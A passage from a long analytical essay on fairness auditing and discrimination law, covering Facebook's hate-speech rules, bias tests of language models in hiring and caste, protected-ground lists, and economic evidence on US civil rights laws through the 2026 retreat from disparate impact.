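In June 2017, ProPublica published internal slides that Facebook used to train its moderators on hate speech. One slide asked whether the company protected female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Facebook protected people according to traits such as race, sex and religion, but not age or occupation. Moderators deleted attacks on a group defined by two protected traits, but the group lost its protection if one of the traits was unprotected. "White men" combined race and sex, while "black children" combined race and age.

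Under the rule, according to ProPublica, Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims because the post targeted only some Muslims. It removed a Black activist's post that said all white people were racist, and suspended her account for a week.

This case is often cited to show the harm in treating groups alike, but it combines two separate problems. The same rule protected Black men but not white children, so symmetry alone cannot explain the result on the slide. The cause was how the rule combined traits. Facebook, now Meta, later fixed this for children. Its hateful conduct policy, rewritten in January 2025, protects age when it appears together with another protected characteristic, so the policy now covers attacks on Black children.

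The policy remains symmetric, since it also covers white people and men. For a time, though, Facebook did not enforce it symmetrically. In December 2020, the Washington Post reported that the company had stopped its software from automatically deleting contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans, to focus on worse attacks on groups such as Black people, Muslims and Jews. The remarks still broke the rules, and users could report them. A rule that is worded the same for every group can also affect some groups more than others. The 2025 policy lets users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, which in practice mostly exposes gay and transgender people to the insult.

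### Language models that notice differences

Recent tests of language models provide better evidence on whether treating groups alike causes errors. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 questions, in eight scenarios, that test whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. Some questions are about facts, such as who is liable to a military draft under American law (men but not women). Others are about values, such as whether calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. A third type of benchmark tests associations between groups and other things, and its results need to be interpreted differently from those of the first two.

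They tested ten models and found that this ability is separate from what other fairness tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken it. A model that has learned never to distinguish between men and women could easily get the question about the draft wrong.

This supports the critics' claim that groups are not interchangeable. It gives less support to their views about oppression, because the draft burdens men. A model can answer the draft question correctly by knowing the law, without any theory of which sex is oppressed. The question about the word "terrorist" is closer to what Hanna and colleagues have in mind, since the answer depends on how people have treated Muslims.

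### Hiring tests in which models favored Black or female candidates

Tests of hiring decisions raise the harder problem of what to call a bias that favors a disadvantaged group. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of equally qualified résumés for 70 occupations, with a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman about 57 percent of the time. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found little bias in simple tests, but when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

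Suppose a model recommends interviews for 42 percent of Black candidates and 30 percent of equally qualified white ones. The rates differ by 12 percentage points, and the lower rate divided by the higher is about 0.71, so a symmetric measure would show a bias. Black candidates, the disadvantaged group, have no shortfall, so an auditor who looked only for harm to oppressed groups would have nothing to report.

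A supporter of anti-subordination might accept that result. Human recruiters have often preferred white names, and a model with the opposite preference could offset some of this. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, warns that people often ignore the history behind "equal opportunity" and then ask only whether excluded groups are getting "preferential treatment". People can easily argue this way about the 0.71 figure when it is reported without that history.

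But nobody decided that these models should make up for anything, and the preference may disappear with a new model or a different prompt. Other tests have had different results. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. Compared with similar white men, women received higher scores and Black men received lower ones. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that another kind of language model, used to match résumés to job descriptions, strongly preferred white names. An auditor who assumed that modern models favor Black candidates would miss the harm to Black men, and an auditor who checked race and sex separately might miss it too. So even someone who cares only about oppressed groups should want to measure gaps in both directions. A preference that nobody chose is a sign that race or sex is influencing the decisions, and the next version of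 the model may be biased against the people this one favors.

### Ranking the groups

An asymmetric measure requires a decision about who is disadvantaged, and people will dispute that decision. Asian Americans have faced long and severe discrimination, yet they did well in Montgomery County's magnet admissions. Men are ahead in most well-paid occupations, but Schoenbaum's male nurse was at a disadvantage in nursing. Fiss's conditions help with the clear cases but don't show how to compare a poor white man with a rich Black woman, and a program that checks thousands of decisions needs an answer for every pair of groups.

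Symmetric measures also depend on contested judgments, though less obviously. As the study by Abdu and colleagues shows, somebody has to choose the groups. Somebody also has to decide which other data serve as proxies for them. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that software developers now decide what makes a variable "racial", which used to be a question for judges, and argues that purely technical methods cannot answer it. Still, a symmetric measure requires fewer of these judgments. Two people who disagree about whether Asian Americans are oppressed can agree on the gap between Asian Americans' acceptance rate and everyone else's.

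The other difficulty is legal, and it affects decisions more than measurements. An American employer that raised Black candidates' scores to make up for past exclusion would probably break the law. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which Xiang and Raji discuss, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighters would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact suit. Kong's proposal for admitting more Black women to a philosophy program would be very hard to defend after the Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions. Canada's Charter leaves more room for such programs.

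Even in the United States, many repairs to unfair programs don't require favoring a group. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that removing an unfair feature from a program is usually just non-discrimination, because there was never a single correct version of the program to depart from. For example, correcting the health care program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would not have given any patient extra points for being Black.

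An auditor can also report which group fares worse, and the history behind the gap, without treating any applicant differently. In the hiring example, the auditor would report that Black applicants' rate was 10 points lower, or 10 points higher, instead of giving only a ratio of 0.75. Readers who follow Fiss and readers who follow Justice Thomas could use the same report without first accepting each other's ranking of the groups.

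## The view that the legal list leaves out people at risk

Hampton objects to how the term "protected groups" describes the people it covers, but other critics worry more about the people it leaves out. Even an auditor who reports gaps in both directions can report only on groups recorded in the data, and researchers and auditors usually choose those groups from discrimination law. A system can therefore treat some people badly for years without anybody noticing, because no legislature has named them.

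### How traits get onto a legal list

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give four reasons why legislators and judges single out a trait for protection. People may be unable to change it. Most decisions based on it may reflect prejudice. The people who have it may be vulnerable, like Justice Stone's "discrete and insular minorities". Society may also have a history of excluding them.

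Immutability works badly as a test, although it sounds like the simplest one. Music schools may reject people for lacking musical talent, even though nobody chooses to be born without it, and nearly every list includes religion, which a believer can change. The other reasons depend on public opinion, which changes slowly. Europeans are still debating whether people with low incomes, little education or obesity face the kind of stereotyping that would justify a new ground.

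A group also needs political support to be added to the legal list. Two Democratic senators from New Jersey have reintroduced a bill to ban discrimination against workers who care for sick, disabled or aging relatives, according to Law360's *Dems Reintroduce Bill Barring Workplace Caregiver Bias*. Caregivers are numerous, and most voters sympathize with them. Stone worried about minorities that could not defend themselves through politics, and such minorities will also find it hard to get a new protected ground enacted.

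### Closed and open lists

An omission matters most when the list is closed and judges cannot add to it. The EU's directives, for example, cover only the six grounds that its treaties name. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes how the EU's Court of Justice has refused to extend the list. The court held in *Chacón Navas* (2006) that sickness was not a ground, and in *Kaltoft* (2014) that obesity was not one either. Someone who is ill or obese has a claim only if the condition amounts to a disability, though the court has since accepted that a long illness can. In *Parris* (2016), a gay lecturer's pension scheme covered a surviving partner only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, which the law had not allowed him to do. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and refused to recognize a new category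 combining the two.

A fully open rule names no grounds. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, says only that everyone is equal before the law. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a third type of rule "semi-closed". Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists grounds such as sex and race and adds "or other status", so judges can accept new grounds that resemble the listed ones. Canada's Charter works in much the same way.

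Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. Under a closed list, a customer would have to show that the letter stood in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Under a more open list, the customer could challenge the practice directly, and the insurer would have to justify it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore recommend semi-closed lists for decisions made by algorithms, and would let companies offer any reasonable justification. They admit that companies would find it harder to know in advance what the law forbids.

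People can also fall between the categories on a list. *A Missing Race* (Grilo, 2026) reviewed American discrimination laws and found that the only federal ones to mention perceived race or multiracial people were those on hate crimes. In the court cases it examined, plaintiffs were least likely to succeed when their own identity did not match the one being targeted. The man whose harassers took him for a Mexican faced the same difficulty.

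### People on the list whom researchers don't test

Fairness research leaves out some people who are on every legal list. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 publications that tested fairness methods on tables of data. They counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, for a total of 280 experiments across 36 datasets. They then compared the traits in these experiments with those named in six international human rights documents, American lending law and European hiring law.

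All eight legal sources cover religion, but none of the datasets recorded it. Three datasets recorded disability or health, but none of the experiments that could be reconstructed used this information to test for unfairness. Privacy law is one reason, because EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on religion and health, and American disability law limits what employers may ask. These rules protect people from having to reveal a trait, but they also make discrimination against them harder to detect.

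Researchers leave out other people when they prepare the data. The COMPAS records that ProPublica published in 2016 sort defendants into six racial categories. Simson and colleagues found 69 publications that used these records, 59 of which gave enough detail to show what had happened to the categories. Only one kept all six, and no other treated Asian or Native American defendants as a separate group. In 38, the researchers deleted the records of some groups, and in 20 they merged groups. Fifty-three ended up with just two categories.

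These choices affect which model looks fairest. Nine papers used data from a Portuguese bank's telephone sales campaign in seven different ways, varying the version of the data, the trait they treated as protected, and the age at which they divided young from old. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven sets of choices and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.75. The rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04, so knowing which model was fairest under one set of choices was almost no help in predicting which would be fairest under another.

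Most of this evidence comes from papers published up to 2021, though a smaller check of 2023 papers found similar habits. Religion has been on the legal lists for decades, so the evidence suggests that adding a ground to the law would not by itself lead researchers to measure the people it covers.

### Asking patients and doctors at Stanford

Fairness research in medicine follows the same pattern. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Sixty-six of them (90 percent) compared demographic groups, mostly by sex, race or age. Fourteen used a social or economic trait such as income or insurance type, ten used a medical one such as cancer type, and four used a technical or institutional one such as the make of scanner. None used disability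 or limited English.

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk then looked for groups at risk without starting from a list or labels in the data. They studied three programs that Stanford Health Care was considering, interviewed 20 people, including clinicians, developers and patients, and held two focus groups of four patients each. Among other things, they asked whether any patients might be more likely to be harmed than others, and they identified eleven groups.

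Six concerned a program that tells doctors when a repeat blood test is probably unnecessary. One clinician worried about patients who had recently bled and were restarting blood thinners. Their results can look stable, so the program might advise against a test, but doctors would still want to watch them for several days. Another mentioned dialysis patients, whose results fluctuate, and could not think of any way the program would be unfair to racial minorities.

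The second program uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity to find people who may have a rare heart disease. A developer pointed out that some patterns suggesting disease in a person of northern European descent can be normal in a young Black athlete. The third predicts which patients are likely to return to the hospital within 30 days. Here people worried about patients who are poor, homeless, or unable to read discharge instructions in English.

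Most of these are concerns rather than measured harms, and they come from one health system. The strongest evidence from Stanford is a developer's statement that earlier versions of the readmission program had worked less well for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental illness. But Mahamadou and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Brown-Mulry and colleagues of a breast cancer screening program that US regulators had cleared. The program worked about equally well across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for certain kinds of image and tumor, so an audit that used only the legal categories would have missed the problem.

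Dialysis patients are at risk because this program may misread their blood tests, and a different program might work well for them. They are not an oppressed group in Young's sense, so replacing "protected" with "oppressed" would not have brought them to anyone's attention, and might have made researchers less likely to think of them.

Belitz, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing categories*, propose a similar approach for educational software, such as programs that choose a student's next exercise. Researchers would survey and interview students, build categories from their answers, and then use ordinary fairness methods to check which students the software serves badly. Categories built for one school may not suit another, so a regulator would have difficulty using them to compare two products. Interviews also can't identify a group that nobody is able to name.

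### Groups that only an algorithm creates

Wachter is concerned with groups that the law does not recognize, some of which have no name. Companies sort people into categories such as dog owners, gamblers and "sad teens" to decide what to show them or charge them. Programs also use mouse movements, clicks or the pixels in a picture to form groups that no person could describe. Wachter calls both kinds "algorithmic groups".

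Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an electricity company that finds that, among customers who drive a certain car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5 percent have disappeared owing an average of €1,000. It then demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in this group and €100 from everyone else. Of every 100 people who pay the larger deposit, 95 would never have left a debt. If the group has the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnicities as the whole country, those 95 have no discrimination claim under a closed list.

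Wachter thinks courts are unlikely to help groups such as drivers of one model of car. These drivers have no history of oppression and no shared identity, and they probably don't know that a company has grouped them. In her account, discrimination law is meant to prevent people from being looked down on, and the company doesn't look down on these drivers. She argues that they deserve protection anyway, because they can lose the same things as victims of ordinary discrimination, such as loans and jobs.

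Wachter uses her theory of "artificial immutability" to explain why this is unfair. A student applying to university can work for better grades, but people can't do the same with a score that depends on mouse movements or a grouping that may change next month, so membership of such a group is as fixed in practice as an inborn trait. She thinks publishing the criteria would not solve the problem, because people would still have no control over them.

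This is a good argument against arbitrary decisions, but it has little to do with groups. The electricity customers would have the same complaint if the company had chosen them at random. A general right to decisions based on sensible criteria would help them more than a place on a list of protected groups.

Scholars also disagree about how common the problem is. Wachter writes that algorithmic groups can rarely be linked to a protected one. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give an example with no such link, but call it far-fetched. If they are right, existing rules on indirect discrimination could cover many of these cases, provided somebody can prove the link. Researchers could find out by checking whether the groups that real companies use have such links.

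### Poverty

Some lists of protected grounds include poverty or something close to it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions "property" and "social origin", and the African Charter mentions "fortune". American lending law protects people who receive public assistance. But Title VII and the EU's directives do not cover poverty. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the US Supreme Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a system of school funding that left poorer districts with less money.

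Software can make poor people pay more without anyone intending it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online store that charged higher prices in rural areas than in big cities, where customers could easily walk to a competitor. City residents were richer on average, so the discount went mostly to people who needed it less. Because income often correlates with ethnicity, some such pricing may count as indirect discrimination, but this gives little help to a poor white customer in the countryside.

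Researchers could test for such effects more often, since many datasets include some measure of income or education. Simson and colleagues suggest that they don't because income is often what a program is supposed to predict, or a normal part of a credit decision. They also suggest that people are more willing to believe that the poor deserve their position than that other groups deserve theirs.

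Poverty does differ from race here. A lender that ignored income would give people loans they could not repay, and almost any price is harder on the poor. Demographic parity between rich and poor applicants would therefore make little sense. Equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, would make more sense. If a lender approves 90 percent of the richer applicants who would repay but only 60 percent of the poorer ones, it is turning away many poor people who would have been good customers, and it could look for better information about them. But these rates are hard to measure because a lender doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

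### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking of groups, found mainly in South Asia and among emigrants from the region. Brahmins are traditionally at the top, and Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", are at the bottom. India's constitution forbids caste discrimination, but no US federal employment statute mentions caste.

Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination in February 2023. Later that year California's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it was unnecessary because existing grounds such as ancestry already covered caste. The state's civil rights agency had relied on existing grounds in 2020, when it sued the technology company Cisco on behalf of an engineer who said two higher-caste managers had held him back. It dropped its case against the managers in 2023 but continued the one against Cisco. In New York, two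 caste bills had failed to advance by June 2026, according to the Coalition of Hindus of North America's *Win for Equality As New York State Caste Bills Targeting American Hindus* (2026).

The Coalition opposed the bills. Its main objection was that people would mostly suspect South Asians, and especially Hindus, of breaking a ban on caste discrimination, even though the ban would formally apply to everyone and a Brahmin could sue under it too. Supporters can answer that a Dalit worker shouldn't have to rely on a judge to read "ancestry" as including caste, and that an employer who has never heard of caste will learn of it from a statute that names it.

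Language models show what can happen when a group is missing from the usual tests. BBQ, the set of questions based on the EEOC's categories, has no questions about caste. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, added some and tested 11 models. They also replaced the names of groups with hints. A passage might mention that one person wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, and then ask a question that the passage doesn't answer. The right response is "unknown". The score is

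S = (1 − u) × (2s − 1)

where u is the share of "unknown" answers and s is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model that answers "unknown" 20 percent of the time, and follows the stereotype in three quarters of its other answers, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model with no preference scores 0.

The eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored an average of 0.60 for caste when the passages used hints. The next highest averages were 0.43 for wealth and poverty and 0.30 for age. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered the average to 0.04 for poverty, but only to 0.23 for caste.

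Some of these models were biased even when the passage named the castes, with scores of up to 0.48. For age and poverty, the average in such passages was only 0.03. This fits the idea that developers have trained their models to avoid stereotypes about familiar categories and have paid less attention to caste, but the text that models learn from may also contain stronger stereotypes about caste. The three commercial models did better. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, scored 0.23 for caste. All three were small versions, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

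Results from other tests are more mixed. In *IndiCASA* (2025), models had similar bias scores for caste and economic status, and often higher scores for disability. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 favored dominant castes such as Brahmins over Dalits. Caste bias may not always be the most severe, but all three tests found caste bias that BBQ's categories would have missed.

### Objections to a longer list

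A longer legal list could weaken enforcement. If every difference in treatment needs a justification, judges will have to hear cases about small differences in car tax, and an agency with a fixed budget will have less time for racial discrimination cases. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius take this concern seriously and add that a short list has symbolic value, because it shows which kinds of discrimination society most firmly rejects. But they also think that seemingly trivial cases may gradually reveal a serious pattern.

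Canada's experience suggests that the danger is smaller than it sounds. Its Supreme Court has been able to add grounds to the Charter since the 1980s but has accepted only a handful. However, the Charter binds governments, and an open list that applied to every private company might bring many more cases. The objection also barely applies to research, because an auditor can measure how a program treats dialysis patients without giving them a right to sue.

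A different problem is that measurements of small groups are unreliable. Suppose an employer's program selects 40 percent of applicants overall and treats a group of ten like everyone else. It will still select three or fewer of them about 38 percent of the time, and so fail the four-fifths rule by chance. For a group of 200, the risk is about 1 percent. An auditor who added 20 groups of ten could expect seven or eight false alarms. New York lets auditors leave out very small groups for this reason. Simson and colleagues concede that there is no easy solution, but they would rather report the figures with margins of error than leave these people out. Interviews avoid the problem, since one doctor can explain why a program will misread a dialysis patient's results.

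The most serious objection is that collecting data about people can hurt them. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that data collected to detect discrimination can also be used to discriminate. Government agencies increasingly ask companies for the data they hold, and details such as language and country of birth can help officials guess who is in the country illegally. Someone who fears this may avoid the service. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with other companies, far fewer were willing to state it.

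Data can also be put to new uses. The US government built a program called PATTERN to estimate whether prisoners would reoffend and to choose suitable courses for them. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, officials began using it to help decide who could leave prison for home confinement, although the prisoners' data had not been collected for that purpose.

Andrus and Villeneuve don't oppose all collection of such data. They note that many American states and cities failed to record the race of COVID-19 patients, which for a time hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino people. They want the groups concerned to have a say in what is collected and why, and they recommend small studies and interviews where these would be enough.

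The risk is greatest for some of the people the usual lists omit. A Dalit engineer whose colleagues don't know his caste has good reason to keep it out of his employer's database. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend that hospitals record patients' preferred language and whether their housing is stable, so that auditors can check whether programs treat them unfairly, but immigration officials might also want those records. To help patients who cannot read their discharge instructions, a hospital could start by printing the instructions in more languages, which doesn't require a record of each patient's language.

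## Whether legal protection has improved the position of the groups it names

Adding Dalits or caregivers to a legal list would help them only if the law itself does some good. Hampton's complaint that the label changes nothing is also strongest if the law changes nothing. The main American laws are about sixty years old, so economists have had plenty of time to look for their effects.

### Black workers' pay after 1964

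Black Americans' earnings began to catch up with white Americans' in the mid-1960s, and economists disagreed about why. Some attributed the gains to gradual changes: each generation of Black children had better schooling than the last, and families were leaving the South for better-paid work in the North. If these changes fully explained the gains, the trend would have continued without the Civil Rights Act.

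Donohue and Heckman (1991), in *Continuous Versus Episodic Change*, compared this explanation with the record since 1920. Gradual causes should produce gradual gains, but they found only two periods of relative improvement in seventy years, the 1940s and the decade after the 1964 Act. Migration from the South almost stopped around when the second period began, and better schooling could not account for gains of that size. The South, where federal officials pressed hardest, also saw the largest improvement. Heckman and Brook Payner had earlier found that Black workers' share of jobs in South Carolina's textile mills stayed small through two world wars and the Depression, then rose sharply from 1965.

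The argument relies on timing and on ruling out other causes, so it can't show how much of the gain Title VII caused. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and the government began checking whether its contractors discriminated. In 1966 Congress extended the minimum wage to farms, restaurants and other workplaces that employed many Black people. Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux (2021) estimate that this extension explains more than 20 percent of the fall in the racial earnings gap in those years.

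Kenneth Chay (1998) examined Title VII more directly by comparing employers it had newly covered with those it already covered. The law exempted employers with fewer than 25 workers until 1972, when Congress lowered the limit to 15. Chay found that Black workers' share of jobs and their relative pay then grew faster at the newly covered employers. Both groups of employers faced the same national economy and the same improvements in schooling, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference.

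The overall gains look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Heckman (1989), in *The Impact of Government on the Economic Status of Black Americans*, noted that Black people's relative position improved between 1965 and 1981 while the gap in real earnings widened. Both can happen at once. For example, if white workers' average pay rises from $20,000 to $30,000 and Black workers' average pay rises from 60 to 70 percent of that, Black workers go from $12,000 to $21,000, but the gap grows from $8,000 to $9,000.

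Average earnings for workers also leave out people without jobs. If the worst-paid Black workers stop working, the average for the rest goes up even if nobody's pay has risen. Patrick Bayer and Kerwin Kofi Charles (2018) therefore counted all men, including those with no earnings. The gap between the median Black man and the median white man narrowed until the mid-1970s, then widened until it was as large as in 1950. The median Black man's rank in the white earnings distribution had hardly moved since 1940. The gap had narrowed mainly because earnings across the country became more equal, and it widened when they became less equal. Black men with college degrees did move up the ranking.

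This is the best evidence for a pessimistic view of the law, because the effect of the Civil Rights Act is hard to see in the median Black man's rank alone. It is compatible with Chay's result, since a law can open jobs to qualified people while prisons, poor schools and factory closures hold others back.

### Women's pay

Women who worked full time earned about 60 percent as much as men in the early 1960s, and still did in the late 1970s. Many scholars concluded that neither Title VII nor the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for equal work, had raised women's pay relative to men's.

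Bailey, Helgerman and Stuart (2024), in *How the 1963 Equal Pay Act and 1964 Civil Rights Act*, tested this conclusion in two ways. The first used women in states that had equal pay laws before 1963 as a comparison group, because the federal laws changed less there. The second compared jobs by the size of the gap between men's and women's pay in 1960, because a law against unequal pay should matter most where the gap was widest. Both comparisons showed that the laws had raised women's relative wages. In a 2022 draft, Bailey and colleagues estimated that women's wages grew 4 to 12 percent more where the laws had more to correct.

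A chart in the NBER's summary of the study, *Legal Changes in the 1960s Narrowed the Gender Pay Gap*, shows the estimates for women and men staying close to zero until July 1965, when Title VII took effect. The estimates for women then rise while those for men barely change, which makes coincidence less likely.

The national figure stayed flat because other changes in the labor market were lowering women's relative pay. The gains went mostly to women who earned less than the median, in jobs such as shop clerk, food service worker and janitor. In such jobs, it was probably easier to show that a man and a woman were doing the same work.

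Bailey and colleagues found signs that firms hired and promoted fewer women after these gains, as one would expect if employers could no longer pay women less. They attribute much of the gains to the Equal Pay Act, so the study provides less evidence about Title VII than its title suggests. Still, it gives a reason not to judge a law by whether a gap closed, because women's relative pay would probably have fallen without the laws.

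### Laws that did little, or may have backfired

Later laws have a weaker record. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allowed many victims of deliberate discrimination to claim damages beyond lost pay for the first time. A study published by the Cato Institute found that the Act had no large effect, good or bad, on protected workers' employment or average wages. It did find that mass layoffs accounted for a larger share of the jobs these workers lost, possibly because discrimination is harder to prove when a worker is laid off along with hundreds of others.

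The Americans with Disabilities Act may have hurt some of the people it names. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist (2001) found that employment fell sharply among disabled men, and among disabled women under 40, after the law took effect in 1992. They thought the cost of accommodations was a likely reason. Other economists have disputed this, partly because surveys identify disabled people by asking whether a health problem limits their work, and the number who say yes can change for reasons unrelated to employers. If Acemoglu and Angrist are right, the Act is an example of the danger Schoenbaum saw in giving only some workers a right to special arrangements.

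Legal protection has therefore sometimes helped the groups it names, but the record gives no reason to think that adding a group to a list will always help it. The clearest gains came in the 1960s and early 1970s, when many employers discriminated openly and the government was trying hard to stop them.

### Experiments with fictitious applicants

Researchers measure current discrimination by sending employers made-up applications that are equivalent except for a name that suggests a race or sex. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 of these for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, up to 1,000 per company. Employers contacted about 23 percent of applicants with distinctively Black names and about 25 percent of those with distinctively white names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

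Kline, Rose and Walters had enough applications per company to compare companies as well. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method designed to limit errors to about 5 percent of the companies identified. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

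All these companies were subject to Title VII, so the differences between them must have other causes. Federal contractors, which had extra duties until President Trump ended most of those duties in January 2025, discriminated less on average. This fits the idea that supervision helps, though contractors differ from other companies in many ways.

Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 24 American experiments since 1989. White applicants received on average 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and 24 percent more than Latino applicants. The gap for Black applicants had not changed in 25 years, while the gap for Latinos may have shrunk a little. Kline, Rose and Walters found a much smaller gap, possibly because the very large companies they studied have more formal hiring procedures.

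Quillian and John Lee (2023) then examined 90 experiments from six Western countries, with more than 170,000 applications, and found that discrimination against ethnic minorities had clearly declined only in France, where it had started from a very high level. Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2023) analyzed 85 experiments on sex discrimination, covering 44 years. They found that discrimination against women applying for traditionally male jobs had declined and may have reversed slightly, while discrimination against men applying for traditionally female jobs had not declined.

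The experiments in the American trend begin a quarter of a century after Title VII, so the figures on race do not show that the law has failed. Suppose that before the law, employers called back 40 of every 100 white applicants and 10 of every 100 Black applicants, and that by 1989 the figure for Black applicants had risen to 30 and stayed there. Experiments in 1989 and 2017 would both find 40 and 30, and an analyst would report no change, although two-thirds of the original gap had gone. Nobody knows the figure for 1960 because nobody ran a comparable experiment, but newspapers printed advertisements for jobs open only to white applicants, which suggests that the gap was large.

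The experiments show that the law, as American agencies and courts have enforced it, has not further reduced racial discrimination at the first stage of hiring since 1989. One reason may be that rejected applicants seldom sue. John Donohue and Peter Siegelman (1991) found that complaints about hiring outnumbered complaints about firing by about 50 percent in 1966, but by 1985 complaints about firing were more than six times as common. A fired worker has seen how the boss treated other people, while an applicant who hears nothing back doesn't know who got the job or whether anybody read the résumé.

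### What people get when they complain

An American who wants to sue a private employer under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC. The agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In fiscal year 2024, it reported obtaining almost $700 million for about 21,000 people, an average of roughly $33,000 each, mostly without going to court. It filed 111 lawsuits that year, about one for every 800 new charges. Most people whose complaints it doesn't resolve have to sue on their own or give up.

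*Rights on Trial* (2017), by Ellen Berrey, Robert Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen, examines a random sample of 1,788 discrimination cases filed in federal courts between 1988 and 2003. Half of the cases settled early, and another 8 percent settled later. Judges dismissed 19 percent and ruled for the employer before trial in another 18 percent. About 6 percent went to trial, and the workers won a third of those, or 2 percent of all cases. Among the settlements whose amounts the researchers could learn, the median was $30,000.

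The researchers also interviewed workers, managers and lawyers. Many of the workers had lost savings, friends or their health during the case, and even some who had settled felt that they had lost. Black plaintiffs were more likely than white ones to have no lawyer, and people without lawyers did much worse. The researchers conclude that the system tends to reinforce the inequality it is supposed to reduce. These findings support Hampton's suspicion of the word "protected" better than wage statistics do, because they describe what happens to people who try to use the protection.

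We can't tell from these figures how many of the losing plaintiffs had suffered discrimination, and the figures don't measure deterrence. If an employer drops a discriminatory test after reading about someone else's lawsuit, its applicants benefit, but the change doesn't appear in a sample of lawsuits. The newly covered firms in Chay's study changed their hiring and pay, though very few of them can have lost a case in court.

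### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the US government has been withdrawing from one part of this system, the rule against unjustified disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to end the use of disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the rule from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. The EEOC had stopped bringing disparate impact cases by June 2026, according to The Employer Handbook, a blog by an employment lawyer.

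The administration's fullest legal argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which is part of the Justice Department and advises federal agencies on the law, wrote the opinion, dated June 9, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. The office argues that nearly every employer could be sued, because nearly every job requirement has worse results for some group. In its view, the safest way for employers to avoid a lawsuit is to equalize results across groups, which means choosing people by race. The opinion's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam.

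The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact claims as a means of exposing hidden intent, and it does not conclude that they are always unconstitutional, but it would limit them in three ways. An employer would need to show only that a requirement is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that this particular requirement caused the disparity, and that an alternative would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking cost into account.

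The first limit would change the law a great deal. The opinion lists high-school graduation requirements among those that officials should presume to be job-related, but a diploma was one of the requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. According to the opinion, that case was different because Duke Power's history created a serious risk that it meant to discriminate. That suspicion is reasonable, but the Court did not rely on it. Under the new reading, a company with the same diploma requirement and a less suspicious history would usually win.

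Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

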